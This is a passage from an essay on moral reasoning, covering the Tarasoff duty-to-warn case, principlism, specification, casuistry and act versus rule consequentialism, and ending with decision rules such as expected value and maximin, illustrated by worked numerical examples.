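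The common law did not usually require people to warn a stranger about what a third person might do. The majority relied on an exception for people with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim, and decided that therapists have such a relationship with their patients. They accepted that psychotherapy needs confidentiality, but thought that preventing violence mattered more.

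Justice Clark dissented because he expected the ruling to lead to more violence. Without a firm assurance of secrecy, he argued, fewer potentially violent people would seek treatment, those who did would say less, and therapists would lose the trust that treatment depends on. Therapists would also give many unnecessary warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, because they can't reliably tell which threats are serious.

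A rule consequentialist could agree with either the majority or Clark, depending on the facts. If one in 50 patients who make such threats would go on to kill, and warnings prevent half of these killings, then a hundred warnings save one life on average. But if the rule also keeps some patients from effective treatment, and two of them kill someone as a result for every hundred warnings, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

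### Balancing four principles

In 1979 Beauchamp and the American ethicist James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which they organised medical ethics around four mid-level principles:

- respect for autonomy, meaning respect for the decisions of people who are able to make their own;
- nonmaleficence, or not causing harm;
- beneficence, which includes providing benefits and weighing them against risks and costs;
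- justice, which concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, explains that he and Childress took their principles from the morality all reasonable people share and from the traditions of medicine, rather than from a moral theory. Doctors have long accepted duties to help their patients and not to harm them. In 1803 the English physician Thomas Percival thought these duties so important that a doctor should not answer a patient's questions truthfully if the truth might kill the patient. Beauchamp and Childress included autonomy and justice partly because this tradition had neglected them.

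Like Ross's duties, the four principles are pro tanto, and none of them ranks above the others in advance. Beauchamp thinks they support narrower rules and judgements without entailing them. When two principles conflict, we may have to balance them, which means judging which has more weight in the circumstances. Sceptics complain that reasoning simply stops at this point. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, describes how Beauchamp and Childress expanded their theory in response, claiming that balancing is more than intuition. In later editions of the book, they allow one norm to override another only if:

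- there are better reasons for acting on the overriding norm than on the other;
- the action has a realistic chance of achieving its aim;
- no morally preferable alternative is available;
- the infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim;
- the agent has minimised any bad effects of the infringement;
- the agent has treated everyone affected impartially.

In the doctor's case, respect for the patient's autonomy and the harm that disclosure might do him both favour silence, while beneficence towards the person he named favours a warning. She may judge that a life matters more than a secret, and that a warning would give this person time to escape. She should then ask whether she could instead persuade the patient to enter hospital. If she can't, she should reveal the threat but not the rest of his medical history, whether he is rich or poor. Similarly, the majority in *Tarasoff*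 wanted therapists to disclose a confidence only when necessary, and then discreetly.

Most of these conditions usefully limit how the doctor may break her promise, ruling out careless or excessive disclosure. Whether she may break it at all depends mainly on whether she has better reasons to warn than to keep silent. Someone who gives more weight to patients' trust could accept every condition and still think she should say nothing.

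### Specifying a norm

The American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed another way of dealing with conflicts between norms in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). We make at least one of the norms more specific, instead of weighing them against each other, by adding clauses about who should act, when, how, towards whom or for what purpose. The new norm must still be recognisably a version of the old one.

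Beauchamp gives the example of the norm "respect the autonomy of competent persons", which does not settle how to treat a woman who used to be competent but now has severe dementia. We might specify that we respect her autonomy by following her advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want. If some directives are vague, we can specify further that a directive must be clear and anticipate the situation that has arisen. Specifying a norm adds to its content, so it is different from defining the word "autonomy".

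The doctor might start with "keep patients' secrets" and "protect people from serious harm". She could specify the first norm as "keep patients' secrets unless a patient has credibly threatened serious violence against an identifiable person and disclosure is necessary to protect that person". If her patient's threat is credible and only a warning would protect the person, this norm no longer forbids a warning, and the norm about harm requires one. Her reasoning now has the same form as in the application model. She uses judgement both in choosing the "unless" clause and in deciding that the threat is credible.

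A colleague might instead specify the norm about harm, so that it tells doctors to protect people from serious harm by any means that does not betray a patient. This also removes the conflict, but it requires the doctor to stay silent. Richardson would choose between the specifications by asking which fits better with the other norms we accept on reflection. The doctor could point out that most people want doctors to report certain infectious diseases, which also reveals a patient's secret to protect others. Her colleague would have to oppose this practice or explain why it is different.

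Justice Mosk agreed with the majority in *Tarasoff* that therapists have a duty to warn if they have actually predicted violence. But he rejected the majority's extension of the duty to therapists who *should* have predicted it, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standards for such predictions.

*Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) discusses specification as a way to keep the application of a theory connected to its foundations. This connection becomes very weak if people simply add an exception whenever the theory gives an implausible result. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Methodology*, illustrate the problem with a principle about consent. If people act involuntarily whenever something external causes them to act, then someone who takes a tutoring job because the pay is reasonable acts involuntarily, which is hard to believe. Adding "unless they want a tutoring job" deals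 with only one case. It is more informative to say that people act involuntarily if something external *that they do not endorse* causes them to act, because we can test this on other cases.

This version gives the right answer about a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint. It seems to give the wrong answer about a man who agrees to an operation because a car has hit him. He doesn't endorse the accident, but his consent is surely valid. So this version needs revising too, but at least we could find this out by applying it to cases.

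### Reasoning from settled cases

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived an older method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, and they noticed that its members often agreed about particular kinds of research while disagreeing about the reasons. Casuists start from cases. Their method runs roughly as follows:

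1. Find cases on which the verdict is settled.
2. State the maxims that these verdicts support, such as "protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens".
3. Compare the new case with the settled ones, and decide which similarities and differences matter.
4. Reach a verdict by analogy, which people may then use in later cases.

Suppose we treat it as settled that someone should have warned Tarasoff. In both her case and the doctor's, a patient told a professional in confidence that he would seriously harm an identifiable person. But the doctor is not a psychologist and may be worse at judging threats. This is a reason for her to consult someone better at it, but hardly a reason to do nothing. The case of the patient having an affair is much less similar, because nobody is in danger. A patient who says only that he sometimes feels like hitting his boss falls somewhere in between.

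The majority in *Tarasoff* reasoned partly in this way. Courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. In a case from North Dakota, the Veterans Administration arranged for a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and the court held the Veterans Administration liable.

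Beauchamp objects that the facts of a case can't by themselves connect it to another. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, we can't conclude anything about what the other should do without adding a norm, such as that people ought to donate marrow to save lives. Similarly, a casuist who compares the doctor with Moore has to assume that danger to an identifiable person is relevant, and that the difference in their professions matters less. Jonsen accepts that maxims inform the casuist's judgement, and that the casuist often has to decide which of several conflicting maxims should prevail. Someone else may instead compare the doctor to a priest who hears a confession. According to Beauchamp, casuistry declined after 1650 because people saw how easily it could justify opposite conclusions.

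Treating a court's decision as a settled moral case is also risky. The judges in *Tarasoff* disagreed, and they were ruling on legal liability. A mistaken moral verdict binds nobody, unlike a mistaken legal precedent, which can still bind later courts. The casuist should therefore rely on people's conviction that someone should have warned Tarasoff, which is probably more widely shared than the majority's legal reasoning.

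Casuists and principlists later moved closer together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* reports that Jonsen came to accept that principles can help justify judgements, and that Beauchamp and Childress came to accept that casuistry is important in formulating and applying principles.

### Do the four principles need a theory?

In 1990 the American philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert published an influential attack on the four principles. They coined the word "principlism" in this article to describe what they thought was wrong with the approach (Annoni 2026). In their view, the principles are little more than chapter headings. "Justice", for example, groups together many considerations about fair distribution but gives no guidance on how to distribute anything. They also complained that no theory connects the four principles or settles conflicts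 between them.

Clouser and Gert preferred Gert's theory, which consists of general rules such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "keep your promises", and a procedure for justifying exceptions. Someone who wants to break a rule must ask whether an impartial, rational person could be willing for everyone to know that anyone may break it in the same kind of circumstances.

Beauchamp replies that he and Childress had insisted since their first edition that medical ethics needs specific rules as well as principles. He thinks that Gert's rules seem to offer more guidance only because they are narrower, and that no system of rules could anticipate every conflict. He also denies that only a single unified theory can justify a moral belief.

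Clouser and Gert seem partly right to call the principles headings, since Beauchamp himself describes beneficence and justice as groups of principles. Nonmaleficence is more definite because it forbids something. But DeGrazia and Millum observe in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* that someone who accepts it must still decide what counts as harm, when harming others is permissible, and which beings the prohibition covers.

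Gert's procedure is not much more helpful in the doctor's case. She would have to ask whether she could be willing for everyone to know that doctors may reveal credible threats. Justice Clark would say no, because patients would stop confiding in doctors, while the majority would say yes. The procedure draws attention to an important part of their disagreement, the effects of a publicly known exception, but does not settle it. Gert accepted that impartial, rational people sometimes disagree about exceptions.

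The complaint about unity depends on how unified morality is. Some philosophers think morality cannot be codified. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* suggests that this would be a serious problem for theories with a single basic principle, but not obviously for one with several principles that have exceptions. Still, a list that includes both autonomy and welfare does not explain why a patient's autonomy should ever outweigh his welfare.

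### How cases can change a principle

DeGrazia and Millum think principlism and casuistry are both versions of reflective equilibrium. Principlists put more weight on general principles and casuists on verdicts about cases, but both adjust principles and verdicts to fit each other. DeGrazia and Millum also look for theories that are plausible in themselves, simple, and precise enough to apply to many kinds of case. They reject attempts to derive all of applied ethics from one principle, partly because of the resulting verdicts. Utilitarianism, for instance, seems to permit punishing an innocent person to calm an angry mob. They claim only that their method can use people's existing beliefs to guide them on new or difficult questions, not that it will lead to the moral truth.

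Doctors' views about life support have changed in this way. According to Beauchamp, doctors once regarded withdrawing various life-saving technologies as killing the patient, and therefore as wrong. After many agonising cases, they and the public came to think that many of these acts only allow the patient to die, and that a doctor must sometimes perform them because the patient has refused treatment. A well-known case involved Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey who had permanently lost consciousness. Her father wanted her respirator turned off, but her doctors refused. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled in his favour, reasoning that her death would be from natural causes, not homicide.

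The principle that doctors must not kill their patients kept its wording, but people stopped thinking it forbade certain acts. They could instead have kept calling those acts killing and made an exception for patients who refuse treatment. This would have permitted the same conduct, so one might suspect that they merely picked a more comfortable word.

We can test the new classification on another case. Suppose a greedy nephew sneaks into a hospital and turns off the respirator of his aunt, who wants to live. He surely kills her, though he makes the same movements as a doctor who turns off a respirator at a patient's request. So we seem to classify the doctor's act as allowing to die partly because the patient had a right to refuse the treatment. If so, we need a moral view about refusing treatment before we can decide whether the principle against killing applies. The application model faced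 the same difficulty about describing facts.

The change also affects the more general claim that killing is worse than letting die. If we call an act "killing" partly because we think it wrong, the acts we call killing will seem worse. An example from the American philosopher James Rachels avoids this problem. Each of two men will inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, and plans to drown the child in the bath. One does so. The other sees his cousin slip and fall, and watches him drown. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

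A single pair of cases can't establish such a general conclusion, because the difference might matter when people's motives are less wicked. But anyone who accepts the conclusion must reconsider Ross's view that the duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to help them. The doctor could then no longer treat her duty to warn as weaker merely because the patient, not she, would do the harm.

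## What makes an act right and how to decide what to do

The doctor may have only a few minutes to warn the person her patient has threatened. If she is an act utilitarian, she thinks her act will be right only if nothing else she could do would produce more well-being, now or in the distant future. She can't work this out in a few minutes, or perhaps ever, and some critics have concluded that act utilitarianism is unacceptable. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) replied that these critics had confused the criterion of rightness with a procedure for deciding what to do.

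### Three objections and Bales's reply

In a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973), he sorts the critics' objections into three kinds.

1. Calculating is impractical. Someone who sees a man drowning and sits down to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help. There are also endless trivial options to compare, such as taking one step to the left or two.
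2. Calculating leads to a regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B. Comparing them is also something she can do or leave undone, so it is a third option, C. Deciding whether to do A, B or C is a fourth, and so on.
3. It would be disastrous if everyone deliberated like an act utilitarian. Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman would prefer 70°F. He reasons that if most people comply, a little extra gas won't affect the war, and if they don't, the war is lost anyway and he may as well be warm. If everyone reasoned like this, they would lose the war.

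The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had answered the first two objections by allowing act utilitarians to follow rules of thumb, such as "keep your promises", when they have no time to think. Critics replied that an act utilitarian must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or consider the case on its merits, so the regress returns.

Bales thought both sides wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the act utilitarian criterion must decide by comparing consequences. An act can have the best consequences whether or not anyone has compared them. If someone jumps straight into the river and saves the drowning man, and nothing else would have been better, he has acted rightly without calculating anything. Since he did not have to calculate first, the regress never starts.

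Bales gives the example of a person in a burning building who stops to calculate whether jumping from the first floor would kill him. He will die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in controlling the world around us. Similarly, an act utilitarian may decide what to do by following rules, tossing a coin or consulting a horoscope. The utilitarian criterion of rightness does not rule out any of these methods in advance, but it is the standard for judging how well they work.

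This reply deals well with the first two objections, but the third is harder to answer. Bales argues that if everyone in England turned up the heating, the war effort would suffer, so their doing so could not be harmless. But if everyone else has already turned theirs up, one more warm room makes no difference. Each person's act may therefore meet the criterion even though together they lose the war. Bales concedes that Brandt may have found a real fault in the criterion if it permits the Frenchman to leave the sacrifice to others. Bales's distinction answers complaints that act utilitarianism is hard to use, but not complaints about its verdicts, such as Ross's about the 1,001 units.

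### Mill's nautical almanac

Bales was developing Mill's reply, in *Utilitarianism*, to the complaint that people have no time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. Mill thought one might as well say that Christians can't be guided by their religion because they have no time to read through the Bible whenever they have to act. He argued that people have had all of human history to learn which kinds of act do good and which do harm, and can express what they have learned in secondary principles, such as the rules against murder and theft.

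Mill compared secondary principles to the Nautical Almanac, which lists the predicted positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors can't do the astronomy on deck, so they take the finished calculations to sea. The comparison also suggests that a rule about promises may be an excellent guide and still be wrong about a particular promise. A misprint in the almanac doesn't change a star's actual position, and a captain who trusts it may run aground.

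Mill thought people needed to appeal directly to utility only when two secondary principles conflicted. Some interpreters regard him as a rule utilitarian, who thinks the best rules determine which acts are right. His comparison of secondary principles to a nautical almanac seems to count against this reading, because an almanac helps sailors navigate but doesn't determine where the stars are.

### When a rule does better than calculation

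An invented example can show how much the choice of procedure matters. Suppose someone has to decide 100 times whether to keep a promise. In 95 of these choices keeping it is better by 10 units of good, and in the other 5 breaking it is better by 10 units, counting all effects, including those on trust. She can't tell at a glance which choices are the exceptions, but she can try to calculate, which takes time and effort worth 0.2 units per choice. The table shows her average loss under each procedure, relative to someone who always makes the better choice without spending any time or effort.

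| Procedure | Cost of calculating | Loss from mistakes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep promises | 0 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 50 |
| Calculate each time, with 10% errors | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 120 |
| Calculate each time, with 3% errors | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 50 |

Calculating is better than always keeping promises only if she makes mistakes in fewer than 3% of cases.

Suppose her 10% error rate is the same for promises she ought to keep and promises she ought to break. She will then wrongly conclude that she should break 9.5 of the 95 promises she ought to keep, and correctly conclude that she should break 4.5 of the other 5. So when she concludes that she should break a promise, she is right only 4.5 times in 14, or about a third of the time. Even if calculating took no time or effort, she would do better to ignore the result.

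We should expect mistakes because, as *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) explains, people often don't know all their options, what might follow from them, or how good or likely these results would be. They also tend to underestimate how much something that benefits them would harm others. Even when they could find out more, it may not be worth the trouble. Someone who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles, and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking, may lose more than they could gain by choosing the better one. And if we knew that other people would break their promises, steal or lie whenever they had convinced themselves that it was for the best, we would have to spend much of our time protecting ourselves.

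According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists therefore think people should normally follow familiar rules about harming, stealing, promising and lying. Consequentialists also have reason to encourage people to take special responsibility for their own children, because children do badly when nobody takes that responsibility. As a result, parents will sometimes spend time or money on their own children even when it could have helped someone else more.

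In the promise example, a person who judges procedures by their results should choose to keep all 100 promises rather than calculate. But 5 of those acts are wrong by the act utilitarian criterion. These claims are consistent because the best procedure available to her may still be imperfect.

A procedure that leads to more right acts may do less good. Hooker imagines one procedure that leads to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 with disastrous results, and another that leads to 1,000 acts whose results all fall slightly short of the best. The second may do much more good, although none of its acts is right by the standard of maximising the good.

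The size of the exceptions matters for the same reason. If keeping one of the 5 exceptional promises lost 500 units instead of 10, always keeping promises would lose 540 units, while calculating each time, with 10% errors, would lose only 169. A simple rule about promises is therefore dangerous when breaking one might prevent something terrible. Hooker adds a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking a promise, though it does not require unlimited sacrifices.

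### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare described a procedure that combines rules with calculation. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles that we learned as children and would feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, we reason as utilitarians, giving equal weight to the equally strong preferences of everyone affected. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only critical thinking. A person who could not think critically at all would have to rely on intuitive principles learned from others. Hare thought real people fall somewhere between these extremes.

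Hare thought, roughly, that we should stay at the intuitive level in ordinary situations, especially when we are hurried, tempted or badly informed. He thought we should think critically when our principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that they were never meant for it, and in calmer moments when we are choosing which principles to live by and teach our children. How much critical thinking a person should do depends on how far she can trust her own reasoning and character, and Hare did not think philosophy could settle that.

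Suppose that 10 of the 100 promises conflict with another principle, such as helping people in danger, and that these 10 include 4 of the 5 exceptions. If the agent calculates only in these 10 choices, with the same losses and error rate as before, she loses 2 units by calculating, 10 from the one mistake she makes on average, and 10 from the exception she misses. Her total loss is 22, which is less than if she kept every promise or calculated every time.

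The approach depends on her recognising the conflicts honestly, which is its weak point. Someone who wants to break a promise can easily persuade herself that her case is unusual. If she treats many more promises as doubtful, she will lose most of the benefit of having the rule.

Intuitive principles are also more than advice on how to find the best act. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, contrasts them with the tips about colour and firmness that a shopper might use to find the most delicious tomato. The shopper cares about firmness only as a guide to taste, but a person with the moral outlook that consequentialists recommend values honesty for its own sake, and feels guilty about lying even when convinced that the lie would do the most good. It may seem hard to feel this way about honesty while believing that it matters only for its effects.

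### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) considers a similar question about hedonists, here people who seek their own happiness. A subjective hedonist tries, whenever possible, to work out what will make him happiest and then does it. A sophisticated hedonist wants the happiest life he can have but does not insist on deciding this way. He may notice that happy people are loyal to their friends for their friends' sake, and try to become loyal in the same way.

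To show that someone could change in this way, Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A professional tells him to think less about winning and devote himself more to the game itself. He does so, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He can admit to himself that he still wants to win, and he would have given up the new attitude if it had not improved his play. The sophisticated hedonist's attitude to his friends meets a similar counterfactual condition, because he would not live as he does if that prevented him from having the happiest life available to him.

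A sophisticated consequentialist has the same structure of motives, with everyone's good in place of his own happiness. *The Alienation Objection* describes this agent as committed to living an objectively consequentialist life without much concern for thinking like a consequentialist. In Railton's example, Juan looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help instead, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking whose need was greatest. If he came to believe such relationships did more harm than good, he would try to change.

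Juan will sometimes do wrong by his own standard. If Linda is unhappy while they live apart, he may spend money on an extra trip to see her when giving it to charity would have done more good. Railton thinks he may still be right to remain the kind of person who would make the trip, since becoming someone who wouldn't might do more harm over his whole life.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton misidentifies the problem. Although Juan isn't thinking about the general good while he comforts Linda, their relationship differs from an ordinary marriage because of the condition on which he would continue it. Railton remarks, when discussing hedonists, that "contingency is not expendability", and most friendships do depend on some condition. Few people would remain friends with someone who turned out to be a murderer, for example. But that condition concerns what the friend has done, whereas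 Juan might end the relationship because of the needs of strangers, even if Linda had done nothing wrong.

This seems a reasonable complaint about Juan as a husband, but it doesn't show that the consequentialist criterion is false. A consequentialist could accept that people should love without any such condition if this would do more good. Railton similarly allows that the happiest lives may belong to people who would reject even sophisticated hedonism, and that a sophisticated hedonist might then have reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton thinks this would not refute the hedonist criterion, because the hedonist would be changing his beliefs to meet it.

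### Hooker's objection

Railton counts Juan's journey as wrong but thinks Juan may be right to be disposed to make it. Hooker finds this kind of combination hard to accept. In his example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. The procedure that consequentialists recommend includes a rule against lying unless disaster threatens, so you tell the truth, which annoys her and creates tension between you. Nobody saw you leave, so a lie would almost certainly have gone undetected and had better results. According to an act consequentialist, you followed the right procedure but acted wrongly.

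Act consequentialists answer that using the right procedure and performing the right act are separate matters. Whether anyone should blame you is a third question, and they usually say that people should blame you only if doing so would do the most good. Hooker points out that, on this view, someone might follow the recommended procedure, perform the right act, and still be an appropriate person to blame, because blaming her would be useful. He admits that this is not inconsistent, but finds it extremely counterintuitive.

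An act consequentialist could give up this view of blame and say that people deserve blame only if they do wrong without an adequate excuse, and that following the recommended procedure is an excuse. This excuse works well for the person with 100 promises, who has no reliable way to recognise the exceptions. We would not blame her any more than we would blame the captain whose almanac contains a misprint. The excuse works less well for you, because you were nearly certain that lying would do more good.

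Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests another excuse. In one of its examples, Clare gives her own child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She knows this is not the best she could do, but she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. You could say something similar about your honesty, since an honest person can't turn it off for one awkward conversation.

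This is a fair answer to Hooker's point about blame, but it makes "wrong" a much weaker criticism than usual. If you acted wrongly but should feel no guilt and have no reason to become more willing to lie, it is hard to see what calling the act wrong adds to saying that a lie would have had slightly better results. Hooker would avoid the conflict by accepting rule consequentialism, which uses the best rules both to guide decisions and to determine which acts are right. An act consequentialist will ask why the rule should decide the matter when someone really knows that breaking it would do more good.

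### Theories that people ought not to believe

The conflict becomes sharper if believing a theory causes the trouble, not just calculating with it. Suppose people who regard promises only as a means to good results break too many of them, while people who accept Ross's theory keep nearly all the promises they should. Act utilitarians would then have to conclude that people ought to believe Ross's theory. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, everyone ought to believe some other theory.

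He denied that this would show the theory to be false. If Satan ruled the universe, he couldn't change which theory is correct, but he could arrange for belief in it to have terrible effects. Since he could do this to any theory, such effects can't refute one. The same distinction counts against an argument for rule consequentialism. Some philosophers have argued that if the aim of morality is to produce good results, we should accept whichever theory will have the best results if people accept it. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* objects that asking which theory it would be most beneficial to accept is different from asking which theory is correct.

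The English philosopher Bernard Williams was less willing to separate them. In 1973 he suggested that utilitarians might get the most utility from a world in which hardly anyone accepted utilitarianism. He left readers to decide whether this would make the theory unacceptable or only show that nobody ought to accept it. The answer depends partly on what a moral theory is. If it describes which acts are right, as astronomy describes where the stars are, Parfit's argument seems sound. But some contractarians think moral principles are terms that people could openly agree to live by. On that view, a principle that people must not believe could not be correct.

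### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

A theory might also imply that most people should not believe it while a few should. Sidgwick discussed a version of this in *The Methods of Ethics* when he asked whether a utilitarian may make exceptions to rules that he wants everyone else to follow. He thought it could be right to do, and privately recommend, what "it would not be right to advocate openly".

Suppose, for example, that the doctor could send an anonymous letter to the wife of the patient who is having an affair. Nobody would ever trace the letter, and it would do slightly more good than harm. The usual argument about patients' trust then gives the doctor no reason to stay silent, and an act utilitarian must conclude that she should send it. But if she published an article defending such letters, patients would stop confiding in doctors, so she should also keep her reasons to herself. Sidgwick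 accepted this and concluded that the view that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept comparatively secret. He admitted that ordinary people reject the idea of one morality for the few and another for everyone else, but he expected the difficulty to disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians, unlike his own.

Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He pictured a small group who know the real justification for the rules and manage everyone else's moral beliefs to produce good consequences. The people they govern can't challenge the justification, because they don't know what it is. He thought Hare's theory created a similar division within a single person, who treats her own honesty and loyalty as useful devices when she thinks critically. Eggleston notes a related objection, that consequentialists who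 advise people not to use the act utilitarian criterion to make decisions seem to admit that it can't be the whole of a society's public morality.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They argue that this helps explain why we should accept the theory despite disapproving of some of its implications. For example, it may be useful for people to disapprove strongly of doctors who betray secrets, even in the rare case where a betrayal does good. Our disapproval of the anonymous letter would then be a valuable habit, not a sign that sending it was wrong.

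If a consequentialist explains our disapproval of the letter as only a useful habit, the same explanation may apply to our approval of saving the drowning man, which would then be weaker evidence for consequentialism than it seemed. Lazari-Radek and Singer would need some other support for the theory, such as Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence. The explanation also doesn't answer Williams's complaint on behalf of the governed, who may object to deception even when it benefits them.

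In practice, consequentialists have strong reasons of their own to distrust secret exceptions. If a doctor is wrong to send an anonymous letter, nobody can correct her mistake without knowing she sent it. The people most confident that they can be trusted with exceptions may also be the most biased. In the promise example, even someone who was right 90% of the time should not have trusted a calculation that favoured breaking her word.

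Some uses of Sidgwick's distinction are less sinister. In a passage in teaching materials from Pomona College, Singer considers the objection that telling people to give a great deal to the poor will put them off morality altogether. He replies that if advocating a less demanding standard would have better consequences, we ought to advocate it, though each of us ought to do more. Suppose that, out of 100 people with equal incomes, 5 would give 30% if asked for that much, and 60 would give 5% if asked for that. Asking for 30% would raise one and a half incomes, and asking for 5% would raise three. Singer published this argument under his own name, so anyone who reads it can see that he thinks they should give more than the public standard requires.

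## Separating the choice rule from the moral theory

Bales separated the criterion of rightness from the way an agent decides. The way an agent decides also has parts, and we can often change one without changing the others. Suppose two doctors hear the same threat from the same patient, and one gives a warning while the other stays silent. They may disagree about ethics, but they may instead have different beliefs about the patient or different attitudes to risk.

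### The parts of a decision system

A decision system is everything that turns information into choices. We can divide it into five parts:

- options, the acts that the agent considers, such as giving a warning or staying silent;
- beliefs about how likely various things are, such as that the patient means what he says;
- values, a ranking of the possible outcomes, often with numbers that measure how much better one is than another;
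- a choice rule, which selects an option once the first three parts are given;
- computation, the means of working out what the rule selects, such as mental arithmetic, a committee meeting or a computer.

The best-known choice rule is to maximise expected value, much as Harsanyi's observer maximises expected utility. The agent chooses the act *a* for which this sum is greatest:

Σ p(s) · v(a, s)

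Here *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, and v(a, s) is the value the moral theory assigns to the outcome if the agent does *a* in that state.

Suppose both doctors think there is a 10% chance that the patient will attack unless someone warns his victim, and that a warning would certainly prevent the attack. The first doctor cares only about people's welfare. She gives an attack a value of −100 and the loss of trust caused by a warning a value of −5. Silence has an expected value of 0.1 × −100 = −10 and a warning has a value of −5, so she warns the victim. The second doctor accepts these figures but thinks that breaking a promise is also bad in itself, and counts it as a further −8. For him a warning has a value of −13, so he stays silent.

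The two doctors' calculations differ only in *v*. If both came to think that the chance of an attack was 20%, silence would be worth −20 and both would give the warning. The first doctor gives a warning when the chance is above 5%, and the second when it is above 13%. So people with different ethical views can use the same method, and their results show how far apart those views are in practice.

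The choice rule and the moral theory are not completely separate. The doctors might have persuaded the patient to enter hospital, but a choice rule can select only from options that someone has thought of. How hard a conscientious doctor should look for further options is partly a moral question.

### Is a choice rule morally neutral?

Two people can also agree about values and beliefs and still choose differently. Suppose one option is sure to yield a value of 40, and another has an even chance of yielding 100 or 0. The second has an expected value of 50, so someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, takes the sure 40.

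Such rules are arguably morally neutral. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, explains that decision theory is usually thought to concern instrumental rationality, the best way for a person to achieve their ends, whatever those are. If you want coffee and believe you must heat water to make it, it is rational to heat the water. This advice does not imply that coffee is worth wanting. Similarly, an egoist, a utilitarian and a follower of Ross could all maximise expected value while valuing different things.

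But now suppose the numbers are lives. A rescue team can save 40 people for certain, or try something that is equally likely to save 100 or nobody. People who disagree about what the team should do disagree about whether it is right to risk 40 lives for the chance of saving 60 more, which looks like a moral question and not just a question about efficiency.

A defender of neutrality could reply that this disagreement should be represented in *v*. If the team's leader values outcomes by the square root of the number of people saved, the sure option has a value of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected value of 5. She can then refuse the gamble and still maximise expected value.

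This works for moderate caution but not for maximin. Someone who follows maximin would rather save 40 people for certain than take a gamble that will almost certainly save a million but might save only 39. As long as saving a million is better than saving 40, and saving 40 is better than saving 39, maximising expected value will favour the gamble once its chance of success is high enough, whatever exact values we give the three outcomes. So a person who always follows maximin is not maximising expected value but using a different rule.

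The reply also has a drawback, because if we adjust *v* until it produces the choices we approve of, the values already include an attitude to risk, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do. The choice rule then looks neutral only because we settled the moral question when we set *v*. Even a rule that is neutral about which things are good may take a side on how to treat people when we can't be sure of the results.

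### Objective and subjective rightness

An act can turn out badly even though the person had good reason to choose it. In *Subjective Rightness*, the philosopher Holly Smith imagines three security guards in skyscrapers hit by aeroplanes. Tom believes that the lifts will fail, so he sends people down the stairs. The lifts would have worked, but the stairs take too long, and everyone dies when the building collapses. Joan also believes that the lifts will fail, but she tells everyone at her former husband's firm to use them because she has a grudge against him. They all reach safety, though they would have died on the stairs.

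Tom's advice and Joan's each seem both right and wrong. Philosophers usually explain this by distinguishing two senses of "right" and "wrong". An act is objectively right if it is the best one in the actual circumstances, and subjectively right if it is the most appropriate given the agent's beliefs. Tom's act is then subjectively right and objectively wrong, while Joan's is the reverse.

Smith's third guard, Pete, shows that we need to say more than that Tom has an excuse because he believed he was doing the right thing. Pete thinks there is an 80% chance that the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that people on the stairs will not get out in time. His moral code tells him to save the people in the building, but he does not know which advice would do so. He sends them down the stairs, which he thinks gives them a 50% chance of survival instead of 20%, and they die. Pete did not believe that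 his act was objectively right, so we can't excuse him on that ground. We still want to say that he chose sensibly given what he thought.

A choice rule is meant to select subjectively right acts, because it works from the agent's own beliefs. Choosing whichever act is most likely to be objectively right can be reckless. In another of Smith's examples, a doctor called Sue can give her patient no treatment, drug X or drug Y. She values complete recovery at 1,000 and death at −25,000.

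| Option | If Y cures him (80%) | If Y kills him (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Drug X | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drug Y | 1,000 | −25,000 | −4,200 |

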